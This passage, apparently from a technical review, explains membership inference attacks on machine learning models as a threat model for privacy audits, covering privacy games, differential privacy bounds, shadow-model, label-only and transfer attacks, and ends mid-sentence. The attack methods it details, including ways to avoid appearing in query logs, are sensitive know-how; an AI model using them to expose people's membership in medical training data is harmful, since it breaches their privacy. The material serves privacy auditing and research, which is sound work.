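# Targeted black-box membership inference as a threat model for privacy audits of machine learning

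## What membership inference and a privacy audit are

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker usually has no copy of that data and has to infer the answer from the model's outputs. In the targeted black-box version, one record is chosen beforehand, and the attacker can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A malicious outsider could run this attack. The model's developers could also use it as the test in a privacy audit, to find out how much the model reveals about its training data.

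Medicine shows most easily why membership can matter. *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy* (Yoo et al., 2025) describes SCORPIO, a system that uses routine blood tests and clinical details to predict whether a cancer patient will benefit from immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of drugs that work through the immune system. Yoo and colleagues trained it on 1,628 patients from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who had 17 different types of cancer. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) points out that anyone who established that a named person's data had gone into SCORPIO would therefore learn that the person had cancer. The paper uses SCORPIO as an illustration and did not attack it. The same discovery about a model of the general population might be useless. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats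 of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) uses the term "confidential context" for data whose source makes membership sensitive, such as an addiction treatment programme, even when no field in the record is sensitive.

### The terms, with one patient

Suppose a hospital holds blood tests from 3,000 cancer patients, one each, and trains a model on half of them. The 1,500 tests used for training are members of the training set. The other 1,500 are non-members, as is the blood test of anyone who never visited the hospital. The adversary (the field's neutral word for whoever does the guessing) wants to know whether the test of one patient, Vera, was used. Vera's test is the target record. The attack is targeted because the adversary chose her record rather than drawing one at random.

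Black-box access, or query access, means that the adversary can only send inputs to the trained model and see its outputs. For example, they type Vera's values into a web form and read "71% likely to respond". White-box access means that they can also see the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. A company that ships the whole model inside a phone app gives its users white-box access, even if unintentionally.

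The adversary can't interpret the 71% without reference models, also called shadow models, which they train or obtain to learn how models behave with and without the target record. They might train twenty on blood tests from another hospital, adding Vera's test to ten of the training sets. If those ten models give her around 70% and the other ten around 55%, the 71% is some evidence that her test was in the target model's training data.

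An attack is scored by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members correctly called members, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members wrongly called members. If the adversary tries 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and declares 100 of the members and 10 of the non-members to be members, the TPR is 10% and the FPR is 1%. The TPR is useless without the FPR, since an adversary who calls everybody a member has a TPR of 100%. Lowering the score threshold for declaring membership raises both rates. The AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarizes this trade-off in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC of 0.8 means that a randomly picked member gets a higher score than a randomly picked non-member 80% of the time.

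A canary is a record that an auditor inserts into the training data to test whether an attack can detect its presence. Auditors sometimes invent the record, for instance a patient with a combination of blood values that no real patient has. Unusual records work well because a model is unlikely to classify an outlier correctly unless the outlier was in its training set, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of privacy definitions.

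They also describe how researchers borrowed the privacy game from cryptography. In this random experiment, a challenger trains the model and an adversary guesses a secret bit. In Vera's case, the challenger flips a fair coin and trains the model with her test if it lands heads, or without it if it lands tails. The adversary then queries the model and guesses how the coin landed. Blind guessing wins half the time, so an adversary who reliably does better must be getting information from the model.

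### From pooled DNA to classifiers

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea back to genetics. Studies that hunt for disease genes compare how common each genetic variant is among patients and among healthy people, and many research groups published only the pooled frequencies, partly to mask the individuals behind them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, set out to solve a forensic problem, and in doing so showed that pooling does not hide people. For each variant $j$ they computed

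$$D_j = |Y_j - Pop_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

where $Y_j$ is the frequency of the variant in one person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), $Pop_j$ its frequency in a reference population and $M_j$ its frequency in the pool. If the person is in the pool, their DNA pulls $M_j$ very slightly towards $Y_j$, and $D_j$ tends to come out a little above zero. At any single variant the shift drowns in noise. Over hundreds of thousands of variants it adds up, and in mixtures of more than forty people Homer and colleagues picked out every contributor without a false positive, including people who had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. The reference population does the job here that reference models do for Vera.

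On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health removed the pooled statistics of individual studies from the public part of its databases (NIH, 2008). It later reversed the policy. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the agency knew of no reported case of anyone matching a person to a study this way outside the research that had shown it was possible.

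Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried the question over to classifiers that an attacker can reach only through queries. Google and Amazon then sold services that took a customer's data and returned a model behind an interface, without disclosing what kind of model it was. The attack works around that ignorance:

1. Train several shadow models on the same service, with data that resemble the target model's.
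2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with other records, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
3. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. Apply that classifier to the target model's output for the target record.

On shopping histories, where the models sorted customers into 100 purchasing styles, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration, compared with a baseline of 50%. Shokri and colleagues also ran the attack without real shopping data. They built artificial customers by changing random records, a few features at a time, until the target model classified them with confidence. Shadow models trained on these records still gave 90% accuracy against Google's model. The attack's accuracy was over 70% against a model of Texas hospital stays.

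### Why a model is more confident about its training records

A classifier returns a probability for each possible answer, and its confidence about a record is, for present purposes, the probability it gives to the correct one. Training consists of adjusting the parameters $\theta$ to make the average error on the training set,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big),$$

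as small as possible, where $f(x_n;\theta)$ is the model's output for record $x_n$, $y_n$ is the right answer and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Every member contributes a term to that sum, so training pushes the output for each member directly towards its right answer. A non-member contributes nothing. The model does well on it only as far as the patterns from other records carry over.

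Membership is easy to infer when a model is overfitted, meaning that it does much better on its training records than on new ones. In the experiments of Shokri and colleagues, Google's shopping model was right on 99.9% of its training records and about 66% of new ones, and 93.5% of the records that the attack labelled as members were members. On a census task, where a Google model scored 84.8% on training records and 84.2% on new ones, the attack did no better than random guessing. That task had only two possible answers, though, which also gives the attacker less information. The accuracy gap doesn't fully explain leakage, since one of the Amazon models had a wider gap than Google's on the same shopping data, 50 points against 34, but leaked less.

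*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) made the connection precise with a game that later became the standard test. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the coin, the adversary receives either a random record from the training set or a fresh one from the population, along with access to the model, and has to say which it was. Yeom and colleagues measure success by the adversary's advantage, $2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1$, which equals TPR minus FPR. An adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Unlike in Vera's game, where the record is fixed and the coin decides whether it enters the training set, the coin here decides which record the adversary receives, so an adversary of this kind cannot choose to target Vera.

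With this definition they showed that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. They built a rigged training algorithm whose models generalised nearly as well as normally trained ones, yet let anyone who knew how to query them determine exactly whether a record was in the training data. Good accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that a model is private.

Confidence is also hard to use as evidence because some records are easy, and any competent model will be confident about them whether or not it trained on them. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) requires a credible audit to separate the membership signal from such differences between records. Current attacks do this with reference models, and many use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed confidence is with the record in the training set and without it.

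### Differential privacy

Attacks show what somebody managed to infer. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead puts a ceiling on what anybody could. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and any set $Y$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in Y] + \delta.$$

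Swapping Vera's record for someone else's can increase the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Smaller ε means stronger protection. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Knolle and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records in the dataset. According to *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024), when both values are small enough, no membership inference attack can succeed with high probability. This includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

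The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, and nobody can determine it by inspecting the finished model. Developers usually obtain it by adding random noise to the parameter updates during training, which tends to reduce accuracy. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US standards agency NIST to help people judge such guarantees.

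### The attacker and the auditor

The same code can serve a blackmailer or the hospital's own privacy officer, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating the two uses as one. The blackmailer wants to learn about Vera from a single model that somebody else has already trained. They may have no way to check their guess, and a guess that leaves real doubt is of little use to them. The privacy officer already has Vera's file and learns nothing new about her, but wants to measure the model's privacy risk. They can measure it well because, unlike an outsider, they know who was in the training set and can train the model again. For each of their datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random selections of patients, so that for every record they could compare about 100 models that had trained on it with about 100 that had not.

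Shokri and colleagues had already suggested the second use, measuring how much a model leaks and how well a defence works. This has since become the main use. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) calls membership inference attacks the primary tool for measuring a model's privacy leakage in practice, partly because their success rate also bounds that of other types of attack.

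Jebreel and colleagues object to using these attacks as a privacy metric. They find that the attacks pose a weak threat under realistic conditions, and conclude that developers who rely on them overestimate the risk and give up accuracy for defences they do not need. This is a serious argument about harm to actual people, but it has less force against the measurement. If Vera's record visibly changes what the model outputs, that is a fact about the training procedure, whether or not a blackmailer could exploit it. Audits can also underestimate the risk, since an attack that finds nothing may have been a weak attack.

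An audit figure therefore needs to come with a threat model, which states who the adversary is and what they can do. Specifying a threat model means answering five questions. First, is the record drawn at random, chosen by an outside party with a particular person in mind, or chosen by the adversary? Second, does the adversary see all the probabilities when they query the model, or only the top answer? Third, what else do they know about Vera, the rest of the training data, and how the developers trained the model? Fourth, does each trial test a new record on the same model, or the same record on a newly trained model? Fifth, does success mean doing decently on average across everyone, or being nearly certain about one person?

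## Who picks the target record: the games that define the threat model

An attack accuracy of 60% can mean quite different things depending on whether the attackers chose the target record or a program drew records at random. Salem and colleagues collected the privacy games published by August 2022. Even among the games for membership inference, they found small differences that can change what a result means. They sort the games partly by where the target record comes from.

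### Three ways to choose a record

If the challenger draws the target record at random, the attack's success measures average-case privacy, the risk to a typical person, though outliers may be at much higher risk. If someone outside the game supplies the record before it starts, the attack's success measures individual-case privacy, the risk to that one person. If the adversary chooses the record, knowing the training procedure and the population distribution, the game measures worst-case privacy, because the adversary will pick the record whose membership is easiest to infer. A training procedure that withstands this attack protects everyone, including outliers.

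An insurer might want to attack the hospital's model to learn whether Vera, an applicant, has had cancer. The insurer targets her because she applied, not because her record is vulnerable. This is the individual case, and a risk figure averaged over all 3,000 patients is a poor guide to her own risk.

The hospital's auditor plants a canary in the training data and is the worst-case adversary, because they can pick the strangest record they can think of.

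An extortionist who wants to send the hospital proof that its model leaks is harder to classify, because any patient will do. They might query the model about a thousand candidates and keep the few for whom the evidence is overwhelming. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes a similar attacker, who already holds the larger dataset from which the developers took their training set and wants to learn which records they used. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) studies a black-box attacker who sorts the candidates before querying any of them. The extortionist cares about how many members they can name with hardly any false positives, which is the TPR at a very low FPR on one model. Their attack isn't targeted, since they use the model's answers to choose whom to expose. It becomes targeted if they settle on the oddest-looking patient before sending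 the first query.

### The standard game and the game with a named record

Random drawing is still the default. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) uses a version of it as the "canonical" game. In the original by Yeom and colleagues, with heads standing for "member", it runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set $S$ of $n$ records from a population $\mathcal{D}$ and trains a model $A(S)$ on it.
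2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record $z$ at random from $S$. On tails, they draw $z$ afresh from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. The adversary receives $z$ and the model, knows $n$ and $\mathcal{D}$, and guesses how the coin landed.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, needed something else. They wanted to know whether forcing a classifier to be equally accurate for different groups makes it leak more about some people than about others, so they had to define the risk to a single person. In their game the adversary names the record:

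1. The adversary picks a record $z$ and sends it to the challenger.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and draws a training set $S$ of $n$ records from $\mathcal{D}$. On heads, they overwrite a random record in $S$ with $z$.
3. The challenger trains on $S$ and sends the result to the adversary.
4. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

Overwriting keeps the training set at $n$ records whether the coin lands heads or tails. Other versions of the game add $z$ to the set, which makes it one record larger on heads. Salem and colleagues think this usually makes no significant difference, because training sets are large and models don't reveal how many records they were trained on.

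The coin picks the record in the standard game and the model in Chang and Shokri's, but the two games are closely related. Salem and colleagues give an equivalent form of the standard game in which the challenger draws $n-1$ records and two extra ones, $z_0$ and $z_1$, and flips a coin to decide which extra to add to the training set. The adversary always receives $z_0$, so the coin decides whether that record was used in training. This is Chang and Shokri's game with a randomly drawn record instead of a chosen one. The adversary's advantage in the standard game is therefore the average, over the population, of their advantage against each record. An average advantage of 0.1 could mean an advantage of 0.1 against everyone, or certainty about one person in ten and random guessing about the rest.

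Chang and Shokri define the privacy risk of a record $z$ as the probability that the most powerful adversary wins:

$$PR(z) = \max_{\text{adversaries}} \Pr[\text{adversary guesses correctly}].$$

$PR(z)$ is 0.5 when the model reveals nothing about whether $z$ was in its training data, and 1 when it reveals this completely. The same game works for both the insurer and the auditor. For the insurer, $z$ is Vera's record and $PR(z)$ is her risk. The auditor looks for the $z$ that maximizes $PR(z)$.

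*How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) derives this maximum for an adversary who plays many rounds against one fixed record. The best adversary uses the likelihood ratio to guess whichever case, record included or excluded, makes the observed output more likely. Its advantage equals the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without the record, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose a model gives Vera more than 65% in 80 of every 100 trainings that include her and in 30 of every 100 that don't, and no other event has a wider gap. The best possible advantage is then 0.5, and the best adversary is right 75% of the time.

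### Replacing the model with a query oracle

In Chang and Shokri's game, the challenger sends the adversary the outcome of training, which Salem and colleagues interpret as white-box access. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) give the adversary only query access, along with further records from the population that it can use, for instance, to train reference models. Cryptographers call an interface that only answers queries an oracle. Here the oracle is a function $O_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns the model's output $f(x;\theta)$, and the adversary never sees $\theta$.

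Putting that oracle into Chang and Shokri's game produces the targeted black-box game:

1. The target record $z = (x, y)$ is settled first. Either an outside party names it or the adversary chooses it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and draws $n$ records from $\mathcal{D}$. On heads, they overwrite one of them with $z$.
3. The challenger trains a model with parameters $\theta$ on the result and keeps it.
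4. The adversary, who has $z$, sends queries to $O_\theta$ and may draw more records from $\mathcal{D}$.
5. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

Targeted black-box membership inference combines two published definitions, but neither paper defines it as a single game. Chang and Shokri's experiments come close, since they assume that the adversary can observe only the model's predictions and its error on each query. None of the nine membership games that Salem and colleagues compare in a table gives the adversary both query access and the choice of record. The closest has query access and an externally supplied target, but that target is all of one person's records. Salem and colleagues also mention that a more general game, by Tramèr and co-authors, can represent a query-only attack on one fixed record.

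The adversary in this game knows $y$ as well as $x$, as in the definition by Carlini and colleagues, so the insurer must know both Vera's blood values and whether she responded to treatment. Query access can never reveal more than the model's parameters would, because anyone who has the parameters can compute the answers to the queries. Vera's risk in this game is therefore at most her risk against an adversary who has the model itself.

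### What "targeted" means elsewhere

"Targeted" has no single agreed use. The closest match in wording comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen records from a trained model without retraining it. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) place their adversary in a "targeted black-box" threat model. The adversary names a set of records, and the challenger unlearns those that were in the training data. The challenger then draws one record from the set, either an unlearned one or one the model never saw, and the adversary queries the final model to determine which kind it is. The adversary therefore chooses the set, but the record is drawn from it at random. The choice of set matters a great deal. Against one unlearning method, the same attack found 8.6% of the unlearned records at a 1% FPR when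 the targets were vulnerable records, and 1.13% when they were random members of one class.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, also target a group. Their adversary sees a collection of artificial texts that somebody generated from private ones, and has to say whether a given private text was among the originals. The auditor chooses a pool, such as the most unusual texts or those with rare labels. The challenger draws the target from the pool and the other private texts from outside it, so that the dataset contains one text from the pool or none at all. If $Adv_r$ is the adversary's advantage with a pool chosen by rule $r$, then

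$$Adv_r - Adv_{\text{random}}$$

measures what the targeting is worth. It is a neat definition, though it needs some care, because each pool gets its own background data and scores from separate pools aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues therefore also combine two pools and score both kinds of text against the same non-members.

In the literature on extracting training data, "targeted" marks a different contrast. Salem and colleagues call an extraction attack targeted when it goes after specific records, and untargeted when any training record will do. That definition would put the insurer and the extortionist in different categories.

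An attack's success rate on a pool of records is an average over that pool. If the hospital audits "patients over 80 with rare tumours", it learns the average risk for that group but can badly misjudge the risk to the one patient the insurer is targeting.

### What stays the same from round to round

An attack's success rate is measured over repeated trials, and different things can vary between trials. Salem and colleagues ask who picks the record. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines four games that differ in which random choices the challenger redraws in each trial and which stay fixed. All four can use the same attack code, and their percentages look alike.

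| Game | Who picks the record | What stays fixed | What "right 70% of the time" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model and record | Challenger, at random | Nothing | A random record, tested against a random model trained this way, gives a correct guess 70% of the time |
| Fixed model | Challenger, at random | The training set and the model | The attack classified 70% of the records correctly for this one model |
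| Fixed record | Outside party or adversary | The record | Over many fresh training sets, the attack was right about this record 70% of the time |
| Fixed record and dataset | Outside party or adversary | The record and all the other training data | Over repeated training on these same data, the attack was right about this record 70% of the time |

The game with a fixed model suits a company that wants to know how much a particular model leaks in general before releasing it. The targeted black-box game is the fixed-record game with query access. Auditors of differentially private training mostly use the game that fixes both the record and the dataset, and they usually craft both to maximize the leak.

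*Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) compares the setups in the last two rows of the table, calling them "average" and "specific". This gives "average" a second meaning. Salem and colleagues average over people, while the "average" setup here keeps the person fixed and averages over the datasets she might have been in. Guépin and colleagues object to averaging over datasets because a record can be an outlier in one dataset and ordinary in another. If Vera has a rare combination of blood values, her risk depends on whether three other patients in the hospital's data have it too, and drawing a new dataset each time averages out this difference.

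In the specific setup, the auditor trains half of the models on the real dataset and the other half on the same dataset with the target record swapped for another. Only the random starting weights vary within each half. Guépin and colleagues give a theoretical argument, backed by experiments, that a record's risk in the average setup is the mean of its specific risks over the possible datasets. In their experiments, the average setup missed many records that the specific setup marked as high-risk. For a hospital that has one dataset and is about to release one model, the specific setup seems the right choice. The average setup is suited to the earlier question of whether people like Vera should worry about this kind of training at all.

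Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, raise a more basic objection. In practice, the hospital trains once, on the data it has. Vera is either in that data or she isn't, and no coin flip decides which model the insurer queries. Humphries and colleagues make this point against games in which the adversary knows nearly all the training data, but it applies to every game with a fixed record. Yeom and colleagues' game does better here because the model is trained before the coin flip and membership is a property of the record.

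The objection describes the insurer correctly, but it doesn't justify the standard game. With one model and one record, the insurer's guess is either right or wrong, so there is no rate to report. Getting a percentage requires varying the patient, the dataset or the training run. The standard game replaces Vera with other people, whom the insurer doesn't care about. Retraining with and without her at least gives a rate for her.

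Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, point out that auditing $m$ records one at a time, with $2R$ trainings each, takes $m \times 2R$ models, or 240,000 for 600 records and 400 trainings each. Their alternative trains fewer models by flipping a separate coin for each of the $m$ records and letting them all share the same models. They compared the two games on 600 images of handwritten digits. Attack accuracy differed by less than 0.01 on average, but the difference varied considerably from one image to another. The shared-model game is good enough for comparing groups, which is how they use it, but less reliable for a statement about one person. It also changes the game slightly, because the other audited records are now in the training set in some rounds and not in others.

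### Stronger adversaries, and how the games rank

So far the adversary has known the population but not the training data. In strong membership inference, which Humphries and colleagues set out next to the standard game, the adversary knows everything except one bit:

1. Fix $n-1$ training records and two candidates, $z$ and $z'$. The adversary knows them all.
2. The challenger flips a coin, adds $z$ or $z'$ to the $n-1$ records accordingly, and trains.
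3. The adversary receives the model and says which candidate went in.

The differential privacy game is the same except that the adversary also chooses the $n-1$ records and both candidates. This matches the definition of differential privacy, which compares two datasets that differ in one record.

A game can keep the dataset fixed between rounds without telling the attacker what is in it, and Guépin and colleagues tested the two choices separately. Giving the attacker the dataset raised the mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792 in the specific setup but brought no such gain in the average setup.

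Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, define one game in which the adversary picks only the record and a stronger one in which the adversary also picks the dataset, and they use the stronger one. They justify this choice with the example of an auditor who checks that a company has deleted somebody's data, and who would know both the dataset and the deleted record. The assumption is far-fetched for an outsider, and Humphries and colleagues describe this kind of adversary as often unrealistically strong.

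The games can be ranked by whether safety in one guarantees safety in another. From the easiest to withstand to the hardest:

1. a random record, with query access;
2. a record of the adversary's choosing, with query access;
3. a record of the adversary's choosing, with the model's parameters;
4. the differential privacy game, in which the adversary chooses the record and the rest of the data.

Each step down the list only adds to what the adversary can do, so a limit on their success at one level also holds at every level above it. Strong membership inference has no single place in the list because its result depends on the choice of dataset and candidates. With the worst possible dataset and candidates, it is the differential privacy game.

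The insurer's game doesn't fit in the ranking either, because Vera is one of the people the standard game averages over, and her risk may be above or below that average.

Differential privacy limits the hardest game, so its guarantee reaches all the others. Humphries and colleagues derive the limit in a few lines. For any adversary, an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee forces

$$FPR + e^{\varepsilon}(1 - TPR) \ge 1 - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad (1 - TPR) + e^{\varepsilon} FPR \ge 1 - \delta.$$

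Adding the two and writing $Adv$ for $TPR - FPR$ gives $(1 - Adv)(1 + e^{\varepsilon}) \ge 2(1 - \delta)$, and hence

$$Adv \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

With δ near zero, the adversary's advantage is at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1, and 0.999 at ε = 8, which is no limit in practice. The older bound of Yeom and colleagues, $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, is already above 1, the maximum possible advantage, at ε = 1.

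Salem and colleagues prove that resisting the standard game doesn't imply resisting the differential privacy game. For example, a training procedure could leak nothing unless the data contain a patient aged 150, in which case it attaches that patient's record to the model. Random drawing never produces such a patient, so the procedure looks safe in the standard game, but an adversary who can choose the record wins every time by choosing a patient of that age.

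The ranking also affects what we can conclude from an audit about other attacks. Salem and colleagues show that a model can resist standard membership inference and still be vulnerable to reconstruction of its training records, because the usual definition of reconstruction assumes an attacker who knows the rest of the dataset. Resistance to strong membership inference, however, does imply resistance to reconstruction. A good result in the standard game is therefore only weak evidence that a model resists reconstruction.

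### Two ways to win without the model

The hospital can't certify that no adversary can tell whether Vera's record went into the model it released last week, however private the model is. If one program always prints "member" and another always prints "non-member", one of them is right, though neither looks at the model. Salem and colleagues warn about this problem whenever the record comes from outside or from the adversary, because a claim about all adversaries includes the one with the correct answer hard-coded. Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn long inputs into short codes. Two inputs with the same code must exist, so a program that prints them exists too, even if nobody knows how to write it. A privacy game avoids the problem by flipping the coin that decides membership after the record is fixed, so that each of the two programs wins half the time.

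A milder form of this can occur in real audits. An auditor who knows which models trained on Vera's record can pick the score threshold that best separates them from the other models, and then report how well it separated those same two groups. With 200 models that include her and 200 that don't, this procedure gives an average advantage of about 0.06 even if her record has no effect on the models. The auditor can avoid the problem by picking the threshold on some of the models and measuring the advantage on the others.

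Drawing non-members from outside the training set, as both Carlini and colleagues and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* do, can also let the target record $z$ itself give away information about membership. Yeom and colleagues deliberately draw non-members from the whole population, even though a "non-member" may then be in the training set by chance. A random member of a random training set has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the population, so in their game $z$ alone gives no information about whether it was drawn as a member, and the attacker has to learn this from the model.

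In an example from Salem and colleagues, half of the population has the record $x_0$, and the other half is spread evenly over many other records. The adversary ignores the model and says "member" whenever the record is $x_0$. Half of all members are $x_0$, so the TPR is 50%. A non-member can be $x_0$ only if none of the $n$ training records was, which has probability $1/2^n$. The advantage is therefore more than $1/2 - 1/2^n$, which is practically 0.5 with only ten training records, even though the model has leaked nothing. The choice of game hardly matters for photographs, where exact duplicates are rare. It could matter for short questionnaires, where many people give the same answers.

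The targeted game avoids this problem because the adversary gets the same record whichever way the coin lands, but common records cause a different one. If one person in a thousand fills in a questionnaire exactly as Vera did, and the hospital trains on 1,500 questionnaires, the data will probably contain an identical one even when the coin toss leaves hers out. An adversary who could tell perfectly whether her set of answers occurs in the training data would therefore have an advantage of only about 0.22. This is arguably appropriate, since a record that so many people share reveals little about Vera.

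Humphries and colleagues also study the case where members and non-members come from different sources, for example when all the members come from one health region. They think this is closer to real attacks than independent draws from a single population. The adversary can then do well by inferring from the model which region supplied the data, without detecting any individual record. Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage in such a game is at most the best advantage in ordinary membership inference plus the best advantage at telling the two sources apart. An insurer who learns that the model was trained on data from Vera's region has learned something about her, but that fact would be just as true if the hospital had left her record out.

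## What query access allows, and how one record is tested

In the targeted black-box game the adversary queries an oracle, but the definition leaves open how much each answer contains. Suppose the hospital also has a model that picks one of five treatments. For a given patient, it could return:

1. the probabilities of all five treatments;
2. the probability $p$ of the correct treatment only, and with it the loss, which for classifiers is usually $-\ln p$;
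3. the top label, meaning the recommended treatment with no probability attached.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, count all three as black-box access, while *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* assumes the first. The model in Vera's case has two possible answers, so "71% likely to respond" gives the adversary the full scores, because the other answer must have 29%. If the web form showed only "likely to respond", the adversary would have only the top label. An operator can also cap the number of queries or alter the answers, for example by adding noise to the probabilities.

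### What the adversary has besides access

"Black-box" limits access to the model. It puts no limit on what the adversary knows or owns, and most attacks need a good deal:

- the complete target record, usually with its correct label, since otherwise the adversary doesn't know which probability to look at;
- data from a distribution like the one that the training set came from;
- the training recipe, such as the type of network and the way the developers trained it;
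- reference models.

Some adversaries with black-box access also know other records in the training set, up to all but one. For example, a former employee may have a copy of the database, while a stranger using a web form does not. This difference in knowledge can matter more than how much detail the model's outputs give. In the game with a fixed dataset, Guépin and colleagues' attacker did much better when it knew the other records.

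Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, tabulate these requirements for several attacks. The least demanding attack needs only top labels, with no reference data or knowledge of the training recipe, but it takes more queries.

### Attacks that see only the top label

Hiding the probabilities looks like a cheap defence, and it does defeat any attack that needs them. What remains is the gap attack, which calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half the tested records are members, its accuracy is

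$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{acc_{train} - acc_{test}}{2},$$

where $acc_{train}$ and $acc_{test}$ are the model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones. Against the Google shopping model that Shokri and colleagues attacked, the gap attack would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 94% for their own attack, which used the probabilities.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, get much of the difference back by sending altered copies of the target record. Take logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a record's features with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a confidence $h(x)$. The distance from a record $x$ to the decision boundary, where the label flips, is

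$$\frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}\log\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

Because $\lVert w \rVert$ is the same for every record, an adversary who finds out how far Vera's blood values have to move before the label changes has recovered the model's confidence, up to a constant factor. Choquette-Choo and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for neural networks, which are close to linear near a data point.

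An attacker can estimate the target record's distance from the model's decision boundary with HopSkipJump, which starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record. Each step uses queries. A cruder option is to add random noise to many copies of the record and count how many the model still labels correctly.

On image classifiers, the boundary attack was at least as accurate as an attack with full scores. On other kinds of data, the noise version came within four percentage points of the full-score attack, using 10,000 queries per record. The MemGuard defence, which adds noise to the probabilities without changing the top label, had almost no effect on label-only attacks. Defences that filter the scores still reveal the top label, so they can only stop attackers who don't use it.

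Li and Zhang ran a similar boundary attack with up to 15,000 queries per record and found little improvement beyond 2,500. With 131 queries, the attack still had an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Li and Zhang conclude that capping queries would probably not work as a defence. The CIFAR-10 result is weak support for this, because the gap attack, which needs one query, had an AUC of 0.815 against the same model, so the other 130 queries added almost nothing. The gap attack's AUC also means that the model was around 63 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on new ones, which is extreme overfitting.

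Their other method, the transfer attack, doesn't send the target record to the model at all:

1. Collect data similar to the training set.
2. Have the target model label them.
3. Train a local copy on those labels.
4. Measure the local copy's loss on the target record, and call the record a member if the loss is low.

The method works because the copy behaves somewhat like the original on the original's training records, even though the copy never trained on them. The method's AUC was 0.94 on the CIFAR-10 model. Vera's record never appears in the query log, so an operator could not detect the attack by looking for it there.

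All these results are averages over many records, mostly from badly overfitted models. Carlini and colleagues noted that label-only attacks could match the average accuracy of attacks with reference models, but left open whether they also work at low false-positive rates. According to *OSLO* (2024), earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and have difficulty reaching a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Losing access to the scores therefore hurts an insurer who needs to be nearly certain about Vera more than the average accuracy suggests. The attack in *OSLO* needs only one query. The adversary uses surrogate models, trained on data from the same distribution, to find a change to the record that should flip a non-member's label, then checks whether the target model's label flips. This also works under query caps, but only for an adversary with good data.

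### Is the loss enough?

Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that an optimal attack needs only the loss on the target record, so an adversary with full scores would gain nothing from the model's parameters and wouldn't even need the full scores.

Their argument rests on an assumption about training, namely that it produces parameters $\theta$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

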